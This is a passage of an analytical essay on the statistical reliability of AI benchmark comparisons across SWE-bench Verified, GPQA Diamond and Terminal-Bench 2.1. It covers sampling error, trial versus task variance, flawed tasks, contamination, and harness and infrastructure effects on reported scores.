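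A reader who assumes a single run can easily infer the wrong denominator. OpenAI's table for GPT-4.1 has seven scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Score | Possible in one run on 477 tasks | Possible in one run on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | No | Yes (273 passes) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.6% | No | Yes (118) |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | No | Yes (166) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7% | No | No |
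| o1 | 41.0% | No | Yes (205) |
| o3-mini | 49.3% | Yes (235) | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 38.0% | No | Yes (190) |

Five of the seven scores could come from a single run on 500 tasks but not from one on 477. This does not establish that OpenAI ran those models on the whole benchmark, though it may have done so for some of the older ones. GPT-4.1 is among the five, and OpenAI states that its 54.6% omits the 23 tasks. That score is presumably an average that happens to match a possible result of a single run on 500. About half of all one-decimal percentages do, so at least five of seven would match by chance more than a fifth of the time.

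*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes the same mistake in psychology. Critics of a series of experiments on smell judged several averages impossible because they assumed one rating per participant. The experimenters replied that each value combined two or three ratings, and some of the averages were possible with the larger denominator.

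The test works much better on a long list of scores produced in the same way. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists 88 scores to two decimals on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, as single runs on 500 tasks would produce. If Vals AI had averaged two runs, about half the scores would be odd multiples of 0.1.

Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score as 59.9% on all 500 tasks and 59.8% on the 484 tasks Epoch AI uses. A single run cannot produce either score, because no whole number of passed tasks gives those percentages. If the leaderboard entry is a single run, Epoch AI probably swapped the two figures, since 299/500 is 59.8% and 290/484 is 59.9%. In that case, GPT-5 Mini passed 9 of the 16 omitted tasks, close to its usual rate, and the conclusion that those tasks hardly affect the score still holds.

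### What per-task results could settle

OpenAI has published the names of the 23 omitted tasks, so Anthropic could remove the uncertainty about them by recalculating Opus 4.1's score from its existing results on the other 477. That score would be between 73.3%, if Opus 4.1 passed all 23, and 78.1%, if it failed them all. GPT-5 would lead by 1.6 points in the first case and trail by 3.2 in the second.

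That would give both scores the same denominator but would not remove the sampling noise. A paired comparison would require both developers to release the result of every trial on every task. If GPT-5's lead on the shared tasks stayed at 0.4 points, that would be about two tasks, too few to be significant with one trial each, however the failures overlap. The largest possible lead for Opus 4.1, 3.2 points, is about 15 tasks. With single trials, it would be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 60 tasks. At a correlation of 0.45, the median in *Legal Research Bench*, they would disagree on about 95. Averages over several trials have less noise, so a lead of that size might be significant in a paired comparison of averages.

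Neither launch post gives per-task results. These results are public for many submissions to the benchmark maintainers' leaderboard, which allowed Qiu to study 129 systems. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists 107 of these submissions, including one that combines GPT-5 with the open-source harness OpenHands and scores 71.8%. A paired comparison of two such submissions would be informative, but it would compare combinations of model and harness, not the runs that the developers reported.

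The harness affects these scores considerably. In Vals AI's common harness, which gives every model only a command line, GPT-5 scored 69.0%, almost 6 points below OpenAI's own figure. The two launch scores also came from different tools and prompts. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly, and set its reasoning effort to high. Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 with two simple tools and without extended thinking, the mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Vals AI's list has no entry for Opus 4.1, so we can't use it to compare the two models under equal conditions.

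A better design would run both models in one harness, several times, on all 500 tasks. Gupta and colleagues did this for 21 models with five runs each. They calculated 95% intervals by treating each model's 2,500 trials as the sample, which is suitable for comparing models on these 500 tasks but makes the intervals too narrow for claims about new tasks. At a score of 75%, an interval based on 2,500 trials extends 1.7 points each way, while one based on only the 500 tasks extends up to 3.8.

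### Faulty tasks and scores near 95%

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

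In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details of one particular solution. One task is to make a program use type hints in Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that aren't in the description, and the last 7 have other faults.

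The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more faults. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Faulty tasks bias scores rather than add noise, because a test that rejects a correct solution will reject it on every run. The standard error of 2.8 points for the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 therefore doesn't account for them. Opus 4.1 failed about 128 tasks, and if those include all 82 faulty ones, faulty tasks make up nearly two thirds of its failures.

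How the faulty tasks change a gap depends on whether they affect both models equally. If both models fail all 82, a 4-point difference on the other 418 tasks shrinks to 3.3 points on the full benchmark, which understates the better model's lead. But if one model was trained on the original fixes and passes ten more of the faulty tasks as a result, it gains 2 points in every run for reasons unrelated to skill.

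OpenAI found signs that this kind of contamination is widespread. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not specify, along with the software version that introduced it.

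Scores have since risen far above 83.6%, the most a model could score if the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty were really impossible. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 95% over five trials in June 2026. By September, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's leaderboard with 97.0%. It failed only 15 tasks, so unless Vals AI used corrected tests, it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Two possible explanations, which a score alone can't distinguish, are that models memorised the fixes and that stronger models are better at guessing what the tests require, for example from naming habits elsewhere in the code.

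Scores this high also leave little room for significant gaps. On Vals AI's list, DeepSeek V4 Pro is three tasks behind Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol is four behind. Neither lead could be significant, even with complete per-task results. In an unpaired test, the highest-ranked model significantly behind Claude Opus 5 is Kimi K3, in eighth place with 93.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

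## Leading models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. The leading models' scores are close together near 95%, as they are on SWE-bench Verified, but the test has only 198 questions. These are a subset of the full set of 448, which domain experts wrote, according to Mercor's *GPQA Diamond*. The questions are meant to be "Google-proof", or hard to answer by searching the web. labindex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, reports that skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Experts in the relevant field scored 81.3% on the Diamond subset.

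### The scores that developers reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reported a score of 94.3% for that model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 93.6% for GPT-5.5 and listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 94.2%. Each question is worth about 0.5 points, so Gemini's 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to less than one and a half questions.

With one trial per question, the standard errors of the two scores are 1.65 and 1.74 points. The unpaired standard error of the gap is √(1.65² + 1.74²), or 2.4 points, so the lead is 0.3 standard errors and the p-value is 0.77. The 95% interval for the gap is −4.0 to +5.4 points.

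Larger leads on this test are also not statistically significant. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.2 (p = 0.45), 3.0 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (p = 0.25) and 4.4 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and cheaper model (p = 0.10). With per-question results, the lead over Sonnet 4.6 would probably be significant, because the two models' results would need a correlation of only 0.32. The lead over Opus 4.6 would need a correlation of 0.66, which is higher than any in *Legal Research Bench*.

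Neither developer says how many trials it averaged. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on a sister model, says only that Google averages over multiple trials on smaller benchmarks. The GRIM test shows that each developer ran the benchmark at least three times if both scored every question, because no whole number of correct answers in one or two runs of the 198 questions gives 94.3% or 93.6%.

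By September the top score had risen to 96.0%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for its new model. The lowest score in the same row is Claude Fable 5's 92.6%. The 3.4-point gap has an unpaired standard error of 2.3 points and a p-value of 0.14. It is borderline, because a correlation of 0.46 between the two models' scores on individual questions would make it significant.

OpenAI also notes that the scores in this table are the maximum at any effort level, which biases them slightly upward. If a model is equally accurate at three effort levels and a developer runs the test once at each, the best of the three scores will be about 0.8 points too high on average, or 0.3 points if each score averages eight runs. The bias is probably small here, since Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 96.3% and 96.1% for GPT-6 Astra at two effort levels.

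Independent runs don't always rank models in the same order as the developers' own figures. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%, while the developers report 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.3% for Gemini. Gemini's score on the same 198 questions was more than a point higher in Vals AI's run, a difference larger than the gap between the two models in either set of results.

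### Intervals close to 100%

The Wilson interval is more reliable than the normal approximation for scores this close to 100%. The table compares the two methods for four scores that developers reported for their own models, again with one trial per question. Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5 comes from R&D World.

| Model | Score | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 91.1% to 97.5% | 90.1% to 96.8% |
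| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 90.2% to 97.0% | 89.3% to 96.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.1% | 90.8% to 97.4% | 89.9% to 96.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 93.3% to 98.7% | 92.3% to 98.0% |

For GPT-6 Astra, the Wilson interval extends 3.7 points below the score and 2.0 points above it, while the normal approximation gives 2.7 points each way. For a model with 196 of 198 answers correct, the normal interval would run from 97.6% to an impossible 100.4%, while the Wilson interval would end at 99.7%.

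The choice of method makes little difference to the interval for the gap. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson limits of two scores, gives an interval of −4.2 to +5.7 points for Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5, slightly wider than the earlier interval.

There is also little room left above these scores. A new model would have to score about 98%, missing no more than about four questions, to be significantly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in an unpaired test.

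### More questions or more trials

If Gemini's true lead over GPT-5.5 were 0.7 points, an evaluator would need about 18,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it with an unpaired test and one trial per question. A paired test, which compares the models question by question, would need about 9,100 if their results had a correlation of 0.5. That is 46 times the size of GPQA Diamond. Detecting a 2-point difference, between 93% and 95%, takes about 2,200 questions unpaired or 1,100 paired. A 3-point difference, between 93% and 96%, takes about 900 unpaired or 470 paired, and the full GPQA set has only 448.

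Repeating questions is easier than writing new ones, and Epoch AI says evaluators usually run the test 8 to 32 times. The table shows how repeated runs change the unpaired standard error of the score gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5, assuming the variance splits evenly between questions and trials.

| Questions | Trials per question | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 2.4 points |
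| 198 | 8 | 1.8 points |
| 198 | 32 | 1.7 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | 1.7 points |
| 396 | 1 | 1.7 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 0.8 points |

Doubling the number of questions reduces sampling noise as much as rerunning the original ones indefinitely. Reruns help more in a paired comparison, but only new questions can show whether these 198 happen to favor one model's particular strengths.

If the comparison is limited to these questions, a 0.7-point gap would be significant with about 23 trials per model. Labindex reports that Gemini led by a similar margin in Artificial Analysis's June runs, 94.1% to 93.5%. Gemini may therefore be slightly better on GPQA Diamond itself, but this is very weak evidence of a lead on other science questions.

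### Prompts, hosting and refusals

Evaluators don't all ask the questions in the same way. Epoch AI found four different prompts in four popular software libraries for running GPQA Diamond, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It then tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort under different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI reports that with only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant.

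In a recalculation, the 6-point difference between 74% and 80% is also not statistically significant, with an unpaired standard error of 4.2 points and a p-value of 0.16. But the test is weak, and would reliably detect a prompt's effect only if it were almost 12 points. A paired test would be more suitable because the same model answered the same questions each time, and the difference would be significant in that test if the per-question scores in the two runs had a correlation above 0.48. However, 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest scores from several settings, so they should differ more than two typical results would. Epoch AI's better evidence is that scores varied by about as much when it kept the same implementation. Prompts may well matter little here, but a real effect of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

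The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts, averaged four runs each, and found that every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment. With gpt-oss, one host never received the correct effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

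Refusals can affect scores far more than the factors above. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some scientific questions, and Vals AI normally passes those questions to Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% under that arrangement and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

### Epoch AI's check of self-reported scores

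Developers run most of the tests in their own tables, so the results could be inflated. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, choosing the best model it had tested from each developer. For each model, it divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch AI's score, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points.

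| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 0.88 |
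| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. The data rule out gross inflation, since with a standard error of 2.7 points, this test would detect 10 points added to a developer's score about 96% of the time. But it would miss an added 3 points, which is enough to change the order of most launch tables, about 80% of the time.

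Epoch AI's standard errors also don't quite fit this comparison. Both scores for a model come from the same 198 questions, so the luck of which questions are in the test cancels out. The standard errors still include that luck, which makes them too large. The 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, are about what the binomial formula gives for one run of 198 questions. Leaving out the random variation in the developer's own runs has the opposite effect.

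Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral published no score itself, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. The other seven scores exceed Epoch AI's by 1.1 points on average. If the variance splits evenly between questions and trials, the trial noise in Epoch AI's runs gives that average a standard error of about 0.65 points, or 0.9 if the developers' runs were equally noisy. The excess is between 1.2 and 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at most.

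A developer's reported score could slightly exceed Epoch AI's without dishonesty, because developers know which prompts and settings suit their models. Agreement between the two scores doesn't prove that they reflect real ability, because a model that had memorised the questions during training would get the same inflated score in Epoch AI's run.

### The ceiling set by disputed answers

Some questions have wrong or doubtful answer keys. Epoch AI estimates that about 8%, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid, according to labindex. A model that answered the other 182 correctly and guessed on those 16 would be marked correct on about four of them, for an expected score of 93.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 are all within half a point of that. Luck on those guesses alone would typically move a single run's score by 0.9 points, more than Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5.

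GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% doesn't fit this picture as well. It amounts to about 190 correct answers, so the model must have matched the official answer on at least 8 of the estimated 16 invalid questions. Guessing would achieve that about 3% of the time. There may be fewer invalid questions than Epoch AI estimated, or the model may be able to predict the official answer even when it is wrong. A blog post from a research group at NYU explains that a capable reader can still work out the intended answer when the question writer's mistake follows a common misconception or is an obvious typing error. Memorised answers would have the same effect. In each of these cases, a higher score is no longer clear evidence that a model is better at science.

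Correcting the answer keys would remove this bias but wouldn't help the test separate the top models. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a short unsigned summary and so fairly weak evidence, reports that leading models scored about 98% on cleaned versions of GPQA and two other tests. On roughly 180 valid questions, that is about four errors. With one trial per question, even a perfect model would not be significantly ahead of a model with four errors, because McNemar's exact test requires a split of at least 6 to 0 on the questions where the two models' results differ.

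### Which developers still report the test

According to R&D World, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated when it reported Mythos 5's 94.1% in June, and planned to stop reporting it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) had already left GPQA out of its results table in May. OpenAI still included the test in September, reporting 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. By then, independent testers were dropping it too. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index on 4 September.

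## Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, with few tasks and repeated trials

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, less than half the number of questions in GPQA Diamond, and evaluators usually run each task several times. Claude Mythos 5's 4.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 is borderline significant if every trial counts as an independent result, but far from significant if each task counts as a single result.

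Each task has a written instruction, an isolated command-line environment with the necessary software and files, limits on time and memory, and tests that run after the model stops. In one task, quoted in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews, keep it under 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on unseen reviews. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes every test.

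Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out in May 2026. It repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some of the repaired tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests, or too little memory for a valid solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) compared 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The rankings stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.958, but some scores changed a lot. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness at 58.0% before the repairs and 70.1% after, while GPT-5.4 in Codex went from 76.0% to 77.3%. The gap between them shrank from 18.0 to 7.2 points although neither model had changed, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

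### Trials and harnesses behind the four scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares four models on the 89 tasks of version 2.1 as follows:

| Model | Score | Harness | Effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | mini-SWE-agent | high |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | mini-SWE-agent | high |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | Codex (OpenAI) | xhigh |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | mini-SWE-agent | high |

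The effort level for GPT-5.5 comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 very likely had five trials per task, like Anthropic's own models. The leaderboard's instructions call for five, and 371 passes in 445 trials rounds to GPT-5.5's score of 83.4%. The scores of Fable 5 (375 passes) and Opus 4.8 (368) also fit 445 trials.

Mythos 5's reported score of 88.0% can't come from a whole number of passes in 445 trials, since 391 passes give 87.9% and 392 give 88.1%. The text of the system card gives the score as "88%", and the table's figure is probably that rounded number with a zero added. If so, Mythos 5 could have passed between 390 and 393 trials, and its lead over GPT-5.5 could be between 4.3 and 4.9 points.

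The different harnesses probably explain little of Mythos 5's lead. Anthropic also ran GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent on its own machines and got 83%. Harbor, which maintains the official leaderboard, got 81% with the same harness and effort level. Mythos 5 therefore leads by 5 to 7 points when both models use mini-SWE-agent, slightly more than in the launch table.

### 445 trials or 89 tasks

Counting each trial as a separate result, the standard errors of the two scores are:

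Mythos 5: √(0.88 × 0.12 / 445) = 1.54 points

GPT-5.5: √(0.834 × 0.166 / 445) = 1.76 points

The gap then has a standard error of √(1.54² + 1.76²), or 2.3 points. The lead is 1.96 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.05. Even the rounding of Mythos 5's score affects the p-value, which is 0.07 with 390 passes and 0.03 with 393.

With the task as the unit, 89 replaces 445:

Mythos 5: √(0.88 × 0.12 / 89) = 3.44 points

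GPT-5.5: √(0.834 × 0.166 / 89) = 3.94 points

The standard error of the gap is now √(3.44² + 3.94²), or 5.2 points, which is the upper limit for an unpaired comparison. The lead is 0.88 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.38 and a 95% interval from −5.7 to +14.9 points.

The calculation with 445 results understates the uncertainty for new tasks, because attempts at the same task are correlated. It also overstates the uncertainty for these 89 tasks, because it treats differences in difficulty between them as random noise.

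Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors in an experiment of almost the same size. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. For the median model, the interval from the pooled runs was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 86.7%, close to Mythos 5's score here. Pooling its runs gave a 95% interval 6.0 points wide, but the correct width was 11.9 points for new problems and 3.5 points for the same 99.

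Zhou and colleagues also simulated results for three of the models. The pooled 95% intervals contained the right value for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

### Using the leaderboard's error bar

How much five trials reduce the noise depends on how often a model's attempts at the same task have different outcomes. Anthropic doesn't publish this for Mythos 5, but the official leaderboard provides some evidence for GPT-5.5.

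The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists an entry at 83.1% ± 1.1. Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard identifies this entry as GPT-5.5 in Codex and lists it at 83.2% ± 2.2. The other entries that appear on both pages also have error bars about twice as long in the copy. The official page therefore seems to show standard errors and the copy 95% intervals, but a reader who saw only one page could easily mistake one for the other.

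If the 445 trials were independent, the 95% interval would be ± 3.5 points. The published interval is only ± 2.2 points because it treats the 89 tasks as fixed and includes only the noise from trials, as Wang noted in criticising these intervals. It implies a standard error of 1.12 points, so the variance within tasks is 445 × 0.0112², or 0.056. The total variance is 0.832 × 0.168, or 0.140, so about 40% of the variance is within tasks and 60% is between them.

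A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found similar proportions in the per-task data for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where differences between tasks made up 50% to 80% of the variance. It also found that 24 of 25 gaps between neighbouring leaderboard entries were within the noise when the task was the unit of analysis.

If the 40% share also holds for Mythos 5, the possible answers are:

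| Calculation | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| These 89 tasks only | 1.5 points | 0.002 |
| 445 independent results | 2.3 points | 0.05 |
| New tasks, unpaired, 40% of variance within tasks | 4.3 points | 0.29 |
| New tasks, unpaired, upper limit | 5.2 points | 0.38 |

Mythos 5 is very probably better than GPT-5.5 at these 89 tasks under the two developers' setups. That doesn't establish that it would be better at another 89 tasks of the same kind.

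Some researchers do want the narrower answer. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares training methods on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using 16 attempts per task and calculating standard errors with the tasks held fixed.

Running more trials per task would barely improve the estimate of how the models compare on new tasks. Going from five trials per task to an unlimited number would lower the unpaired standard error from 4.3 to 4.1 points. An evaluator would need about 620 tasks with five trials each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4.6-point gap.

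*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that its trained model passed 73 of 89 tasks in one run, compared with 60 for the model it started from. This 14.6-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but its 95% interval ran from 1.8 to 26.8 points. Averaging over five trials somewhat reduces the gap needed for significance. Mythos 5 would have needed a score of 91% to 93% for a significant unpaired lead over GPT-5.5's 83.4%.

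### What per-task pass rates would add

Calculating the paired standard error for new tasks requires each model's pass rate on each task. The difference on a task is Mythos 5's pass rate over five trials minus GPT-5.5's. The standard deviation of the 89 differences, divided by √89, is the paired standard error. Mythos 5's lead would be significant if that standard deviation were below about 22 points.

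The lead amounts to about 20 more passes in 445 trials, and its significance depends on how those passes are spread across tasks. If Mythos 5 passed one more trial than GPT-5.5 on each of 20 tasks and tied on the rest, the lead would be clearly significant. If the 20 passes came from four tasks that Mythos 5 always passes and GPT-5.5 always fails, the evidence would be weak, since McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125 for a split of 4 to 0. It would be weaker still if GPT-5.5 won every trial on a few other tasks.

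The correlations in *Legal Research Bench* allow a rough estimate of the likely result. At their median of 0.45, the paired standard error for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 would be 2.5 points and the p-value 0.07. The p-value would be 0.13 at the lowest correlation and 0.01 at the highest. The per-task results could therefore show that the gap is statistically significant or that it isn't, and Anthropic has them for both models from its own runs on mini-SWE-agent.

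Pairing doesn't always reveal a significant difference between closely ranked models, though. Zhou and colleagues compared models problem by problem, and 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbours in their ranking were still not significant.

### Variation between runs of the same model

Repeated trials are still worth running, because a single run of an agent (a model working with tools over many steps) can be misleading. In the 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation between whole runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

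They traced the variation to tiny early differences, with two runs of the same model usually diverging within the first 1% of the text. In one case, at temperature zero, two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens (pieces of words) before one planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

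Because of such accidents, a weaker model's success on many tasks depends on luck. DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4% on one harness, solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, less of the variance was within tasks, and models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of problems. The models wrote a single answer at a low temperature, without tools, so small differences had less opportunity to grow. On a harder set of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that 27% to 42% of tasks changed outcome band across five runs of the same model.

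A small benchmark also has more noise between runs. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become 3.6 points on 89. GPT-5.5's error bar implies a little less, about 2.5 points for a single run. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 had run only one trial per task, a 4.6-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.17, even when testing only whether the models differ on these 89 tasks. Averaging five trials makes that narrower claim fairly secure.

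It also helps explain why Harbor and Anthropic got 81% and 83% for GPT-5.5 in the same configuration. If each averaged five trials, noise between trials gives the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap. A difference between their machines could also produce it.

### Memory, time limits and other differences between laboratories

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on how computing resources affect benchmark scores. Anthropic had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. It then ran the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest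 had no limit.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount (1×) | 5.8% | none |
| Three times that amount (3×) | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to the 3× limit, the extra room mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that limit, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which avoids the problem.

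The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each.

A difference between two laboratories' machines biases the comparison because it affects every trial in the same direction. Suppose one laboratory's setup adds 2 points to its model's score. With five trials on each of the 89 tasks, noise from trials gives the gap a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 2 points are only about 1.3 standard errors. With 100 trials per task, the standard error falls to 0.33 points, and the same false lead looks more convincing because it is now six standard errors.

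For Mythos 5, Anthropic used the 3× memory limit that it recommends in its own study. The official leaderboard runs on a service that also allows short bursts of extra memory, so the largest differences in the study probably don't apply here. Anthropic reports that scores vary by just under 2 points across moderate settings. That would not explain the whole 4.6-point lead, but subtracting 2 points would raise the p-value for the same 89 tasks from 0.002 to about 0.08.

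Time limits are another possible source of bias. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed trials on version 2.1 ran out of time, with the share ranging from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness. Most of that gap disappeared when they extended the limit to as much as 32 times its standard length, so Codex's advantage came mostly from speed.

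Because the limits are in minutes rather than steps, a model's score also depends on how quickly its provider's servers respond. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but it hasn't measured the effect. A developer can test its own model on dedicated hardware, while outsiders generally have to use the public service.

In independent testing, Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 in Codex at 57.30%, 26 points below the score in Anthropic's table for the same model and harness. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, which is about four standard errors even in the most cautious calculation. A lower effort level is one possible explanation, since Vals AI's Codex runs took less than half as long as its runs of GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, which scored 76.40%.

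Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless both setups are documented and matched. This threshold seems too low for a benchmark of 89 tasks. Anthropic says ordinary binomial confidence intervals are 1 to 2 points, but with 445 trials and a score of 83.4%, the interval extends 3.5 points each way. If the score is used to estimate performance on new tasks, the interval extends at least 6 points each way, assuming 40% of the variance is between trials of the same task.

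Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. According to the release note, every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. This removes much of the advantage of faster servers, but the new version has fewer tasks than version 2.1, so it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

### Fable 5's score mixes two models

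Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic released it to the public with additional classifiers, programs that screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. In 93 of the 445 trials (20.9%) in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench run, a classifier intervened and Claude Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial.

Fable 5's 84.3% therefore combines the results of two models. It passed 375 trials, but the published figures don't show how many of those passes came from the 93 trials that Opus 4.8 finished. Fable 5's pass rate on the other 352 trials could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Leaving out the 93 trials wouldn't give a fair comparison with GPT-5.5, because the classifiers don't intervene at random and the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than average.

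The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably lowered Fable 5's score. Fable 5 is 3.7 points behind Mythos 5. Because the underlying model and the tasks are the same, only trial noise contributes to the gap's standard error, which is about 1.5 points (p ≈ 0.01). The drop is a little larger than expected, though. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark, so using it in 20.9% of trials should lower the score by only about 1.1 points. The other 2.6 points could be chance (p = 0.08), or Opus 4.8 may be weaker on the kinds of tasks that trigger the classifiers, or may do worse when it takes over halfway through.

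Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points, or four trials out of 445. That lead isn't significant for new tasks (p = 0.87 at the upper limit) or for these 89 tasks (p = 0.57). If the classifiers had lowered Fable 5's score by one more point, it would have been behind.

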